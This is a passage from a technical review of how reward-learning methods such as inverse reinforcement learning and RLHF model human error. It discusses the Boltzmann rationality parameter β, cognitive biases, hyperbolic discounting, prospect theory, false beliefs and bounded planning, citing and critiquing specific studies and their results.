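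Their simulated people crossed a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles, where each colour had its own reward. In a calibration phase, the researchers assigned a person four known rewards in turn, collected five pieces of feedback on each, and found the β that made this feedback most probable. They then used that β to infer an unknown reward from five new pieces of feedback. When the feedback was very noisy, the fitted β led to much better inferences than a default of 1, and did about as well as the true β. When people were more reliable than the default implied, the default did little harm.

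Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise using a low estimate of β when its value is uncertain. Too high an estimate makes the observer overconfident, as it did with the six walks, while too low an estimate mostly makes the observer less certain.

They also offer a proof that, if the person never errs, the true reward has the highest likelihood whatever β the observer assumes. But the proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, and the claim is false in general. For example, a person who never errs and mildly prefers the park goes there every day. Under any positive, finite β, that record is more probable if the preference is strong than if it is mild. The simulation results are consistent with this objection. Setting β too low barely affected how well a robot performed using the inferred reward, but it increased the error in the reward values. Underestimating β is therefore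 safer for a machine that only needs to find the best route than for one that must weigh how much a person wants different things.

Fitting β also helped with some simulated demonstrators who were not Boltzmann-rational. Ghosal and colleagues simulated demonstrators who undervalued the future and gave too much weight to the most intense moments. They measured regret on a scale where 0 means the robot does as well as it would with the true reward and 1 means it does no better than moving at random. Regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted one, and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases. Fitting β brought no improvement for simulated optimists, who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. The β that best described an optimist varied more from one reward to another, so a β fitted on some rewards worked poorly on others.

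The assumed β also affects what a robot asks next. A robot can choose the question it expects will reduce its uncertainty most, which depends on how reliable it expects the answer to be. Even when β was the same for every kind of feedback, the most informative kind was demonstrations when people were reliable and comparisons when they were unreliable. A careless demonstrator can take any of a huge number of routes, many of which reveal little about the reward, whereas in a comparison the robot can pick two routes so that the person's choice between them is informative.

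In 2022, the researchers tested this with seven people. They deliberately made demonstrations hard by having the marker move six times a second and keep sliding in its last direction unless the person steered. Fitting β improved the inferences from demonstrations (p = 0.02), and the evidence was stronger when the robot chose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). It made no detectable difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Besides the small sample, the main weakness is that calibration requires people to pursue a reward someone else has assigned, and they may be more or less careful when pursuing their own goals.

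### Different situations

A driver may be steady on a familiar road and erratic at an icy junction. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the single β in the whole-route model with a function of the situation s:

P(route) ∝ exp(−Σ β(s) · cost(s))

The sum runs over every situation on the route. Both β(s) and the cost are weighted sums of features such as ice or traffic. Only their product appears in the sum, so swapping the two sets of weights leaves every probability unchanged, and an observer watching one driver cannot tell which set describes what the driver wants. Lerner solves this by watching several people who share a goal but differ in reliability, so the weights they have in common are the costs. This works only because β(s) and the cost are restricted to weighted sums. If β(s) could take any value at each place, an observer could double the cost of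 the junction, halve everyone's β there, and predict the same routes.

The formula also represents unreliability oddly. Setting β to zero at the icy junction removes the junction's cost from the total, so the driver no longer minds passing through it. The driver's turns there do not become more random, because the driver still chooses each one according to the costs further on.

Lerner's results are preliminary. The method recovered the weights of simulated agents in a small grid world, but Lerner did not complete the planned experiments, including those on recordings of people playing a cooking game.

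### Different judgements

People can also differ in how reliably they answer the same question. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's Linda problem, people read about a politically active philosophy graduate, then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, although it cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Someone trained in statistics may avoid this mistake, but a β that depends only on the question would discount their answer as much as everyone else's.

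Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for each judgement. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training of language models on people's comparisons of answers.) A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the person's choice reflects a cognitive bias. Then

β = logistic(k(θ − D))

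where the logistic function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The threshold θ is the value of D at which β equals one half, and k sets how sharply β falls around it. For their larger dataset they used k = 30 and θ = 0.4, so a D of 0.3 gives a β of 0.95, and a D of 0.5 gives 0.05.

They tested the method on two sets of multiple-choice questions. BRU has 205 questions covering eight biases, and CogBias has about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. They reduced each question to a choice between an unbiased and a biased answer, and simulated human labels, with three out of four favouring the biased answer. They then trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train a language model, and counted how often the language model gave the unbiased answer.

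| Language model | CogBias | BRU |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with β = 1 | 1.8% | 9–10% |
| Trained with β set per judgement | 67.6% | 49.2% |

Before any of this training, the language model gave the unbiased answer to 42.4 per cent of the CogBias questions, so the method more than undid the harm from the biased labels. On BRU, the 8.3-point gain over the untrained model was not statistically significant, with only 21 test questions.

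Fixed β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did about as badly as 1, because giving every label the same β cannot change which answer has more support. On a single question with one unbiased label and three biased ones, the fitted reward favours the unbiased answer only if its label has more than three times the β of each biased label. Scoring the question instead of the answer also fails, because it gives all four labels the same β. When Horter and colleagues tried this on BRU, the model gave the unbiased answer only 9.4 per cent of the time.

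The method depends on how accurately its judge can identify bias. For 21 of the biases in CogBias, the judge identified the more biased answer over 85 per cent of the time, and the share of unbiased answers rose by more than 80 percentage points. For four biases, the judge was right less than 55 per cent of the time, and the share rose by at most one point. The judge also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias, which the researchers used to reverse its scores where it was consistently wrong. They acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer risks being paternalistic. That risk is greater in matters of taste, where there is no correct answer to check the judge against.

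### Differences nobody noticed

A person can also choose badly because they missed something. One of two chatbot answers might contain a false claim that takes ten minutes to check. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log-odds of choosing one option over another as

log-odds = η + β · Δ

Here Δ is the difference in reward that the person would see after considering everything relevant. The nonnegative multiplier β measures how much attention the person gives that difference in this comparison. The default η covers influences such as a habit of choosing the first answer. The costly-information derivation of the Boltzmann formula motivates the model.

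If people split evenly between two answers, the answers may be equally good, or people may have missed a large difference. An observer using the Bradley–Terry model always concludes that they are equally good. Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking when most people get every comparison right. Xing gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, worth 2, 1 and 0, and no defaults. At one scale of attention, the numbers are:

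| Comparison | True gap | β | People choosing the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A or C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| B or C | 1 | 2 | 88% |

With equal numbers of each comparison, the Bradley–Terry model gives A a reward of 0.98, B 1.11 and C 0. It ranks B first because B's advantage over C was easy to see.

No set of rewards can fit these choices exactly. The log-odds are 0.4 for A over B and 2 for B over C, so they should be 2.4 for A over C, but they are only 0.4. Xing proves that an exact fit exists only if the log-odds add up in this way around every loop of comparisons. The inferred rewards can still be wrong when the choices pass this test. If people consistently favour a familiar format, for example, the log-odds can still add up, but the observer mistakes the habit for part of the reward.

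If there are no defaults and every comparison gets some attention, most choices in each pair go to the better option. Counting majorities would therefore have ranked A first. But the choices cannot show how much better A is, because any rewards in the same order fit them with suitable values of β. If the defaults can also vary from pair to pair, rewards in any order will fit.

Collecting more labels does not remove these ambiguities. Even when β is known and there are no defaults, low attention makes labels much less informative. If β times the reward gap between two options is 0.1, an observer needs more than 320 labels to tell which is better with at most a 5 per cent chance of error. Halving attention roughly quadruples that number.

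Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. No set of rewards could reproduce about 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log-odds, compared with 2.5 per cent expected from chance (p = 0.008). This is evidence against a single reward scale, but the misfit is small and need not come from inattention, since pooling votes from people with different tastes, or on different prompts, can produce the same pattern. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the result to p = 0.06.

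Xing's other case study used an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The researchers knew the true gap between the bars' distances from the target, so they could measure β directly, and it varied sixfold between people. Average response time was 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and fell to 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Response time therefore gave some information about the size of the gap, while the choice itself gave almost none. But both bars were clearly visible, so the experiment does not show that response time could distinguish a small gap from one that people overlooked.

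### Discounting an answer or reversing it

If β cannot be negative and the model includes no default, a choice of A over B is either evidence for A or no evidence at all. Horter and colleagues' method could recover the unbiased answer because one label in four supported it. If all four had supported the biased answer, lowering their β values would have weakened that evidence but could not have turned it into evidence for the unbiased answer.

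A negative β reverses the evidence from a choice. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, let a robot learn a positive or negative β for each expert who compares its movements. But reversing the sign of every reward and every β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. For the same reason, an observer can't distinguish a sensible walker who likes quiet from a backwards one who likes shops.

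Hosseini and colleagues' method starts with equal trust in every expert and no assumption about the reward, so the first update follows the majority. In 200 simulated runs with three reliable experts and one who gave reversed answers (β = −1), the method always found the right reward, but it never did with one reliable expert and three reversed ones. When an expert reversed answers only some of the time, the method estimated a β near or slightly above zero, so it gave that expert's answers little weight but didn't reverse them.

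An observer therefore needs a theory of who errs and when before deciding which answers to discount or reverse. Ghosal and colleagues base theirs on tasks with known rewards, Horter and colleagues on a judge that recognises named biases, and Hosseini and colleagues on the assumption that reliable experts outnumber those whose answers should be reversed. On questions like the Linda problem, most people make the same mistake, so an observer who trusted the majority would assign a negative β to a statistician who answered correctly.

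## What if people's errors are systematic rather than random?

Someone walking through a town can stop at a nearby stall, which is worth 1 to them, or carry on to a shop several streets away. They plan only a few steps ahead, so they never consider the shop and always stop at the stall. An observer knows what the stall is worth to them but thinks the shop is equally likely to be worth 0.5 or 4.

Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the chance of stopping at the stall is 62 per cent if the shop is worth 0.5 and 4.7 per cent if it is worth 4. One stop therefore favours a value of 0.5 over 4 by about 13 to 1, and three stops by more than 2,000 to 1. An observer with the correct model learns nothing about the shop's value from these stops, because the walker would stop at the stall whatever the shop was worth.

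Random errors tend to cancel out over many choices, but this walker makes the same error every time, so more data makes the observer more confident in the wrong value. Lowering β slows this but doesn't prevent it. At β = 0.1, each stop favours the lower value by only 1.2 to 1, but fifty stops favour it by more than 10,000 to 1.

The language models that Horter and colleagues trained on simulated labels with a fixed β failed in a similar way. They gave the unbiased answer 47.9 per cent of the time when biased and unbiased labels were equally common, but only 1.8 per cent of the time when biased labels outnumbered unbiased ones by three or five to one.

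The alternative is to put the bias into the human model. Researchers usually keep the exponential but replace an option's actual value inside it with the value a biased person sees in it.

### Temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they value.

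Hyperbolic discounting models temptation by giving a reward d days away a weight of 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k means a more impatient person. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow feels like $55 today, so the person takes $100 today instead. But $100 in 30 days feels like $3.23 and $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44, so a month ahead the person prefers to wait for the $110. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

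Most IRL methods assume exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward by the same factor γ for every step of delay. Each extra day of delay then reduces the reward's value by the same fraction, so the passage of time alone never changes which of two rewards the person prefers. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, cite a proof from 1955 that only exponential discounting has this property.

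A hyperbolic discounter's behavior depends on whether they foresee changing their mind. In Skalse and Abate's example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step after that are worth 30. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which is better than going home for 0. After joining, though, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

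- A naive planner doesn't foresee this, so they join and never exercise.
- A sophisticated planner does foresee it and never joins.
- A resolute planner sticks to the original plan and exercises.

All three have the same reward function and discount rule. An observer using the ordinary Boltzmann model would probably conclude that the sophisticated planner dislikes the gym. The naive planner would seem either to enjoy having a membership or to choose at random.

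Evans and colleagues built naive and sophisticated planners into a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice, who is naive, sets off for the café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth is sophisticated and has similar tastes, but she takes a longer route that avoids the doughnuts. The value of an action a in situation s, seen from d steps away, is

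value(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + expected value(s′, a′, d + 1)

Here U is the undiscounted reward, s′ is the next situation and a′ is what the person expects to do there. Alice predicts a′ using a delay of d + 1, which is how the choice looks to her now. Beth predicts it using a delay of 0, which is how the choice will look when she gets there. Both then choose by softmax, so they also make random errors.

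The observer starts with a prior over the type of planner, the rewards, k, β and what the person believes about the shops, and updates all of these together. It infers from Alice's walk either that her choices are very noisy or that she is naive. If she is naive, the café must be worth more to her than the doughnuts, or she wouldn't have headed for it. But it can't be worth much more, or she would have walked past the doughnut shop instead of going in.

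In another test, the model was given three walks, two ending at the doughnut shop and one taking the long route to the café. It gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A model that did not account for temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise.

Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 54 per cent said the person preferred the café. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 47 to 61 per cent, which includes an even split, so the result shows only that people don't simply count visits, although Evans and colleagues count it as agreement with the model. In a separate experiment, 120 people rated explanations of a single walk and rated temptation highest, but they had already seen two walks that suggested a liking for the café. Other participants, who hadn't seen those two walks and wrote their own explanations,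 gave temptation less often than ordinary preferences or false beliefs, such as not knowing that the nearer doughnut shop was open.

Alice is also fictional, so nobody can check what she really prefers. The experiments test whether the model's inferences match people's, which is a weaker test than whether those inferences are right. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority.

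Hyperbolic discounting may not always be a mistake. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) mentions a widely adopted theory in which a reward might disappear at a constant rate that the person doesn't know. If their belief about the rate follows an exponential distribution with mean k, they should expect the reward to survive for d steps with probability 1/(1 + kd), which is the hyperbolic discount function. On this account the person is being cautious, and a machine that corrected their impatience would be overriding a reasonable belief.

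The two accounts make different predictions about the $100. Someone who fears losing the money should take 30 days without a loss as a sign that the risk is low. With k = 1, they now give a reward one day away a weight of 31/32, so $110 tomorrow is worth about $107 today and they still wait. A change of mind on the thirtieth day is therefore evidence of temptation rather than this kind of caution.

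### Many biases from one equation

Evans and colleagues wrote a model for one bias. Chan and colleagues wanted to compare many, so they started from the Bellman equation, which defines perfect planning, and changed one part at a time:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)]

The value of a situation is what the best action brings on average, counting the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next situation. P is the probability of each next situation.

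| Part changed | Bias | New version |
|---|---|---|
| max | Random error (Boltzmann) | An average of the actions' values, weighted by exp(β × value) |
| P | Illusion of control | Each probability raised to the power n, then rescaled |
| P | Optimism or pessimism | Each probability multiplied by exp(ω × value of the outcome), then rescaled |
| r | Prospect bias | log(1 + r) for a gain, −c · log(1 + \|r\|) for a loss |
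| r + γV | Caring about peaks | The larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV |
| γ | Short-sightedness | A smaller γ, or planning that stops after h steps |
| γ | Hyperbolic discounting | (r + V)/(1 + kV) in place of r + γV |

The last row differs from the model of Alice. It gives a reward of 1 the usual weight of 1/(1 + kd), but each step of delay adds k to the reciprocal of the value, whatever the size of the reward. Two delayed rewards therefore keep the same order as both get closer in time. A simulated person who plans this way has the hyperbolic curve but never changes their mind at the doughnut shop.

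Chan and colleagues simulated people because experimenters can't assign a bias to a real person and don't know anyone's true reward function. They generated 20 random decision problems, each with ten situations and two actions, where each action led at random to one of two next situations. Three situations carried a reward, and each reward had four possible values, so there were 64 possible reward functions. The observer watched 3, 15 or 30 steps and calculated an exact posterior over these functions. Its score was the log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function. Lower is better, and an observer that gives all 64 equal probability scores ln 64, or 4.16.

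When the observer assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10 but the person had a different bias, its inferences could be worse than the prior it held before seeing any behaviour.

The example of the stall and the shop shows how this can happen. Without any inference, the observer gives each of the shop's two possible values a probability of one half, which gives a log loss of 0.69. After seeing three stops at the stall, the Boltzmann observer has a log loss of almost 0 if the shop is worth 0.5, but 7.7 if it is worth 4. The average is 3.9, because log loss heavily penalises confidence in the wrong answer.

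In many cases the observer did better than this by assuming the right type of bias, even with the wrong strength. Chan and colleagues also tried an observer who assumed that a short-sighted person discounted future rewards steeply, when the person in fact stopped planning after a few steps, and then tried the reverse. In both cases the observer did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality.

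### Why a biased person can reveal more

More surprisingly, Chan and colleagues also found that when the observer had the correct model, every type of bias except prospect bias had at least one strength at which the person revealed more about their reward than a perfectly rational person did. After 30 steps, the most informative people were strong optimists (ω = 3.16), followed by people with n = 0.1, who treated all possible outcomes of an action as about equally likely, and then Boltzmann choosers with β = 10. These are the best settings for each type, and many others, especially extreme ones, made inference harder.

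A person's behaviour reveals their reward only where a different reward would have made them act differently, and a perfect planner often acts the same way under many rewards. One of the test problems was an icy grid with holes, where a fall carried a penalty of 10 and one move in five slid sideways. Next to a hole, a rational person steps away from it, whichever of two prizes is larger. An optimist ignores the danger and heads for the larger prize, so an observer can tell which prize is larger.

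Prospect bias may have been the exception because people with this bias still plan perfectly, but for a distorted reward. They therefore have no obvious reason to behave in more varied ways than a rational person.

Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging into a lane with two slower cars. The driver gave speed one of four weights, and an observer had to infer which one. Assigning equal probability to all four would give a log loss of ln 4, or about 1.386. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the driver planned and told the observer how many.

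| Steps planned ahead | Log loss |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 |
| 5 | 0.824 |
| 7 | 1.383 |

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged between the two cars, however much they cared about speed, so the observer learned almost nothing. Among drivers who planned three or five steps ahead, those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake the car in front, while the others merged. A log loss of 0.690 is about what an observer would score by narrowing the four rewards to two. An observer who could identify one of the four rewards but couldn't tell the other three apart would score 0.824.

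People's biases don't necessarily help an observer who uses the Boltzmann model. Optimists were the most informative people in these results, but Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β brought no improvement for them. Chan and colleagues say that an observer needs a precise model of a bias to benefit from it, though an approximate one may be enough to beat the Boltzmann assumption. Their simulated people also had one known type of bias each, while real people have several at once, some of which psychologists may not have discovered. More recent work has also relied on simulated people. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) inferred what trained programs were paying attention to as they drove in recorded traffic scenes.

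### When the correct model is not enough

Chan and colleagues' observer chose among at most 64 reward functions. Skalse and Abate prove that if rewards can take any value, even a correct model of human choice and unlimited data can fail to narrow down the reward function enough.

Suppose a person can take 3 now or start a course that pays b₁ now and b₂ at the next step. They discount hyperbolically with k = 1, so the course is worth b₁ + b₂/2 to them. That value is 2 whether the course pays 0 and then 4, or 2 and then 0. Even with random errors, their choice probabilities are the same in both cases, so an observer cannot learn which is true, however many times the choice is repeated.

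A machine designed to serve the person's long-term interests might plan with γ = 0.9. The course is then worth 3.6 in the first case and 2 in the second, so it beats taking 3 now only in the first. The machine can't determine which option to recommend. Skalse and Abate show that if the weight the person gives to the next step differs from γ, the same problem arises in nearly every task that is certain to end, whatever the true reward function.

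The ambiguity matters because the machine discounts future rewards less than the person does. If it only had to predict the person, or act for them using their own discounting, it would need only b₁ + b₂/2, which it can infer if it already knows β and the value of the alternative. So an observer that models a bias correctly may still be unable to infer what the person would want without the bias.

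### Risk

People also misjudge gambles in consistent ways. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, used cumulative prospect theory, an economic model of how gambles seem to people. It turns a gain R into R^α, so large gains seem less different than they are, and gives losses a separate exponent and multiplier. It also distorts probabilities:

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

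With g = 0.6, for example, people treat a 5 per cent chance as if it were 13 per cent. The model then applies softmax to the distorted values.

In one study, 30 people imagined driving towards a yellow light. If they ran a red, they would pay a $500 ticket, but if they stopped, they would pay a fine for returning a rental car late. When the light turned red only 5 per cent of the time, accelerating was better on average, yet most people stopped. The Boltzmann model can't reproduce this with the true payoffs, because it makes the better option more likely than the worse one, or equally likely when β is zero.

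In another task, people stacked cups with a robot. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain, while a taller one earned 105 but fell over 80 per cent of the time, so it was worth 21 on average. In a laboratory test, ten people built the stable tower in 75 per cent of trials. Under prospect theory, overweighting small chances makes the tall tower more attractive, but with α = 0.5, its 105 points feel only 2.3 times as large as 20, which is enough to make the stable tower the better choice.

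The Boltzmann model's failure was visible in these studies because Kwon and colleagues had set the payoffs. In reward inference, the observer doesn't know the payoffs and has to infer them from the choices, so the model could fit the choices perfectly with the wrong payoffs. Whatever the value of β, an observer using the model would have to infer that the tall tower was worth less than 100 points.

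Prospect theory matched people's choices much more closely in both online studies, but this is weak evidence for it. The theory has several extra parameters and can predict that most people will choose the worse option, so it was almost bound to fit better wherever they did. The laboratory test was more demanding, because the robot had to use its model to predict which cups a person would reach for. People finished sooner with the prospect-theory robot, and it got in their way less. Kwon and colleagues also found that when one option at the traffic light was much better, people chose it 93 per cent of the time, which suggests that the bias matters most in close decisions.

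Prospect theory assumes that people start with a definite probability, which they then distort. In an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People prefer to draw from the first urn whether red or black wins a prize. No single belief about the second urn explains both choices, since the urn would need to hold fewer than 50 red balls and fewer than 50 black ones.

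Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, model systematic errors by assuming that the person considers a range of probabilities and judges each option by its average cost under the worst probabilities in that range. The person minimizes ordinary expected cost if the range contains only the true probabilities, and plans for the worst case if it contains every possibility. The observer infers both the range and the cost function, which is a reward function with the sign reversed.

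In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) put this measure of risk inside a Boltzmann choice rule and tested it on ten people in a driving simulator, who had to follow an erratic car closely without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the car in front had a 30 per cent chance of slowing down. One cautious driver stayed about six car lengths back, and the researchers' model inferred that this driver put the chance between 50 and 85 per cent. An observer who assumed that the driver knew the true chance would have to attribute the whole following distance to the driver's preferences, such as a dislike of being near other cars.

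For this driver, the error in predicting the distance between the cars was about 22 per cent lower than under a risk-neutral model. It was 13 to 14 per cent lower for a driver who seemed unsure how often the other car would speed up, and no lower for one who seemed indifferent to risk. The risk-sensitive model had only a minute of driving to learn from, and it sometimes predicted that the cautious driver would brake earlier than they did when the cars were far apart.

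### Better predictions, similar rewards

Tests on real people mostly measure how well a model predicts behaviour, because nobody knows the true rewards. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, also compared the rewards inferred under different human models. They used existing recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Their model contains several planners that share one reward function but add up rewards over different numbers of steps, and it estimates from the situation which planners the person is using.

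On roads and traffic it had not seen before, the model's top prediction matched the pedestrian's action 64.7 per cent of the time, compared with 54.9 per cent for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. For drivers, it matched 71.8 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent. But changing the human model altered the inferred rewards little more than repeating the training did. The two methods' rewards had a correlation of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. When Kim and colleagues retrained their own model from a different random start, its rewards had correlations of about 0.80 and 0.87 with the first set.

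This is far milder than the damage in Chan and colleagues' simulations. One likely reason is that Chan's short-sighted planners give no weight to anything beyond their horizon, while Kim's have a learned estimate of what lies there. A walker who planned like Kim's would have some idea that the distant shop was worth visiting, so stopping at the stall would be real evidence that the walker preferred the stall.

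Neither the similarity nor the better predictions show that either set of rewards is correct. A program that copied people's actions without inferring any reward predicted those actions better than both methods, with 68.9 per cent for pedestrians and 79.4 per cent for drivers.

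## What if the person plans poorly, believes something false or is still learning?

A woman who likes shops may still walk through the park every morning because she is reading the map upside down. Neither hyperbolic discounting nor prospect theory describes her mistake, since she weighs rewards sensibly and is only wrong about where each street leads. Someone who knows the map may stop thinking before finding the best route, or follow a habit, and someone who has just moved to the town may still be learning the streets. Researchers model these people by describing the process that produces a choice and working out which errors follow from it.

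### Acting on a false belief

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, keep the soft Q-values of maximum causal entropy but calculate them from what the person believes will happen:

Q(s, a) = expected value, under T, of r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)

T is the probability the person gives to each next situation s′, and V is that situation's soft value. An ordinary observer assumes T matches the true probabilities. Here the observer knows neither T nor the reward r, so it can't tell someone who likes shops and has a swapped map from someone who likes quiet and has a correct map, because both take the same route.

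To separate the two, Reddy and colleagues first watch the person do tasks whose reward they already know. Suppose an observer thinks the woman's mental map is equally likely to be correct or swapped, and she takes the route she believes is better five times in six. After six mornings, five through the park and one along the high street, the observer still can't tell whether she prefers quiet or shops. Then a friend twice asks her to post a parcel on the high street, and both times she sets off through the park. Because the observer knows where she wanted to go, these trips make the swapped map 25 times as likely as the correct one. Combined with the six mornings, this gives odds of 24 to 1 that she likes shops.

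One known task is not enough to identify her beliefs. If the observer has only seen her sent to the high street, the belief that every turning leads there would explain anything she does. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks, and in some experiments they also rule out beliefs in outcomes that no available action could produce.

In one experiment, a simulated person crossed a 7-by-7 grid with scrambled controls, so that pressing "left" might move them down. An observer who assumed the person understood the controls failed to learn the person's reward. An observer who first estimated the person's beliefs about the controls from known tasks, with 1,000 demonstrations of each, learned the reward accurately. Estimating the beliefs and the reward together, without known tasks, worked better than guessing but much worse than the two-stage method.

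Their study of real people used Lunar Lander, a game where players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The twelve players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. The researchers tried different versions of the game's physics, and the players' actions looked most sensible in one that was slower than the real game. A program then helped the players by working out where each button press would have taken the craft in the slower game and choosing the action whose result in the real game came closest. With this help, players landed more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the craft carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

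This is good evidence that the assistance works, but weaker evidence that the players held the false belief. The assistance cut the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, and a slower craft is probably easier for anyone to land. Someone who understood the physics but had slow reactions might also play as if the game were slower. The study did not infer rewards from the players, so the only evidence that this method improves reward inference comes from simulated people.

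### Stopping the search early

Someone with a correct map can still fail to find the best route. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, point out that the Boltzmann probability of an option depends on its true value and not on how hard that value is to work out. In their example, someone in a maze heads for an orange star rather than a blue one when both are easy to find. In a second maze, the orange star is no further away, but finding the way to it takes more searching, and the person settles for the blue one. The Boltzmann model gives the same probabilities in both mazes, so it has to treat one of the choices as noise.

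*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models how a person searches for a plan. The person starts with a random limit on how many situations they will consider. They explore outwards from where they are, and pick the next situation to consider with probability proportional to exp(−f/γ), where f is the cost of getting there plus a rough estimate of the distance left to the goal, and γ sets how erratic the search is. When they reach the limit, they follow the plan they have until it ends or something unexpected happens, and then plan again.

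The model still uses an exponential, but applies it to which ideas come to mind. Once the person has a plan, they carry it out without slips, so one mistake in the plan can affect several actions in a row. The probability of a series of actions under a given goal is the total probability of all the plans that would produce it. There are too many plans to add up, so the observer simulates a sample of plans for each goal, extends them as the person moves, and gives more weight to those that match the person's actions.

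An observer of this kind can infer a person's goal even when the person fails to reach it. In one test, a person who wants a blue gem behind two locked doors uses their only key on the first door and gets stuck. The observer still concludes that they wanted the blue gem, because opening the first door would have looked like progress to someone who searched only briefly for a plan.

Eight people watched ten such routes and guessed the goal as each one unfolded. Their guesses had a correlation of 0.89 with the planning model's and 0.51 with a Boltzmann observer's. Part of this gap probably comes from the choice of β. The Boltzmann observer used β = 1, a goal worth 1 and a discount of 0.9, which made a step towards the goal at most 1.2 times as likely as a step away from it. Turning back was therefore almost no evidence about the goal under this model, whereas the human viewers took it as a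 strong clue. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues later simulated Boltzmann-rational people as a test, they set β to 50.

The results on accuracy are also mixed. The ordinary Boltzmann observer has to evaluate every situation in advance, and in three of the four test domains it could not finish. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues added a version that was given the situations the person would visit, so it had to evaluate only those. A quarter of the way through each route, the planning model's top guess was right more often than this version's in three of the four domains, but three quarters of the way through, the Boltzmann version was right more often in all four. The planning model's clearest advantage is that it doesn't need this information in advance and uses much less computation. On routes from five real people, its top guess at the three-quarter point was right 79 per cent of the time in the gem maze,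 which had three possible goals, and 73 per cent of the time in a word-building puzzle, which had five.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues choose the distribution of budgets by hand. Jacob and colleagues estimate it from behaviour, along with the reward where that is unknown:

P(a | s) = Σ P(b | person) · P(a | s, R, b)

The sum is over every budget b, which is how long the person searches. The sum takes little computation for any search that improves step by step, because a twenty-step search also produces the results of every shorter one.

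The observer's conclusion depends on whether they treat the planning budget as a fresh draw each time or as a lasting trait. The walker always stops at a nearby stall worth 1 and never reaches a distant shop, which is worth either 0.5 or 4. The observer assumes an even chance that the walker is too short-sighted to consider the shop, and that otherwise the walker follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1. If foresight varies independently from visit to visit, three stops favour the lower value by 3.7 to 1, and fifty stops by more than a billion to 1. If it is a fixed trait, the odds are 1.5 to 1 after one stop, 1.2 to 1 after three and almost even after ten, because each further stop makes short-sightedness a more likely explanation.

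Jacob and colleagues' model draws a new b at every step. But they fit P(b | person) separately for each person or group, so their observer could still conclude that this walker never looks far ahead.

They tested the model on three tasks:

| Task | Comparison model | Unknown search budget |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting moves in a maze | 20% | 44% |
| Working out which colour a speaker means, by players' skill | 83.9% | 84.0% |
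| The same, by difficulty of the round | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Predicting chess moves, by player's rating | 43.8% | 44.2% |

The large gain came from simulated people who planned exactly as the model assumed. Even for them, the model got more than half the moves wrong, although it recovered their search budgets almost perfectly. Jacob and colleagues attributed the remaining errors to the inferred rewards, so knowing how far someone looks ahead was evidently not enough to work out what they wanted.

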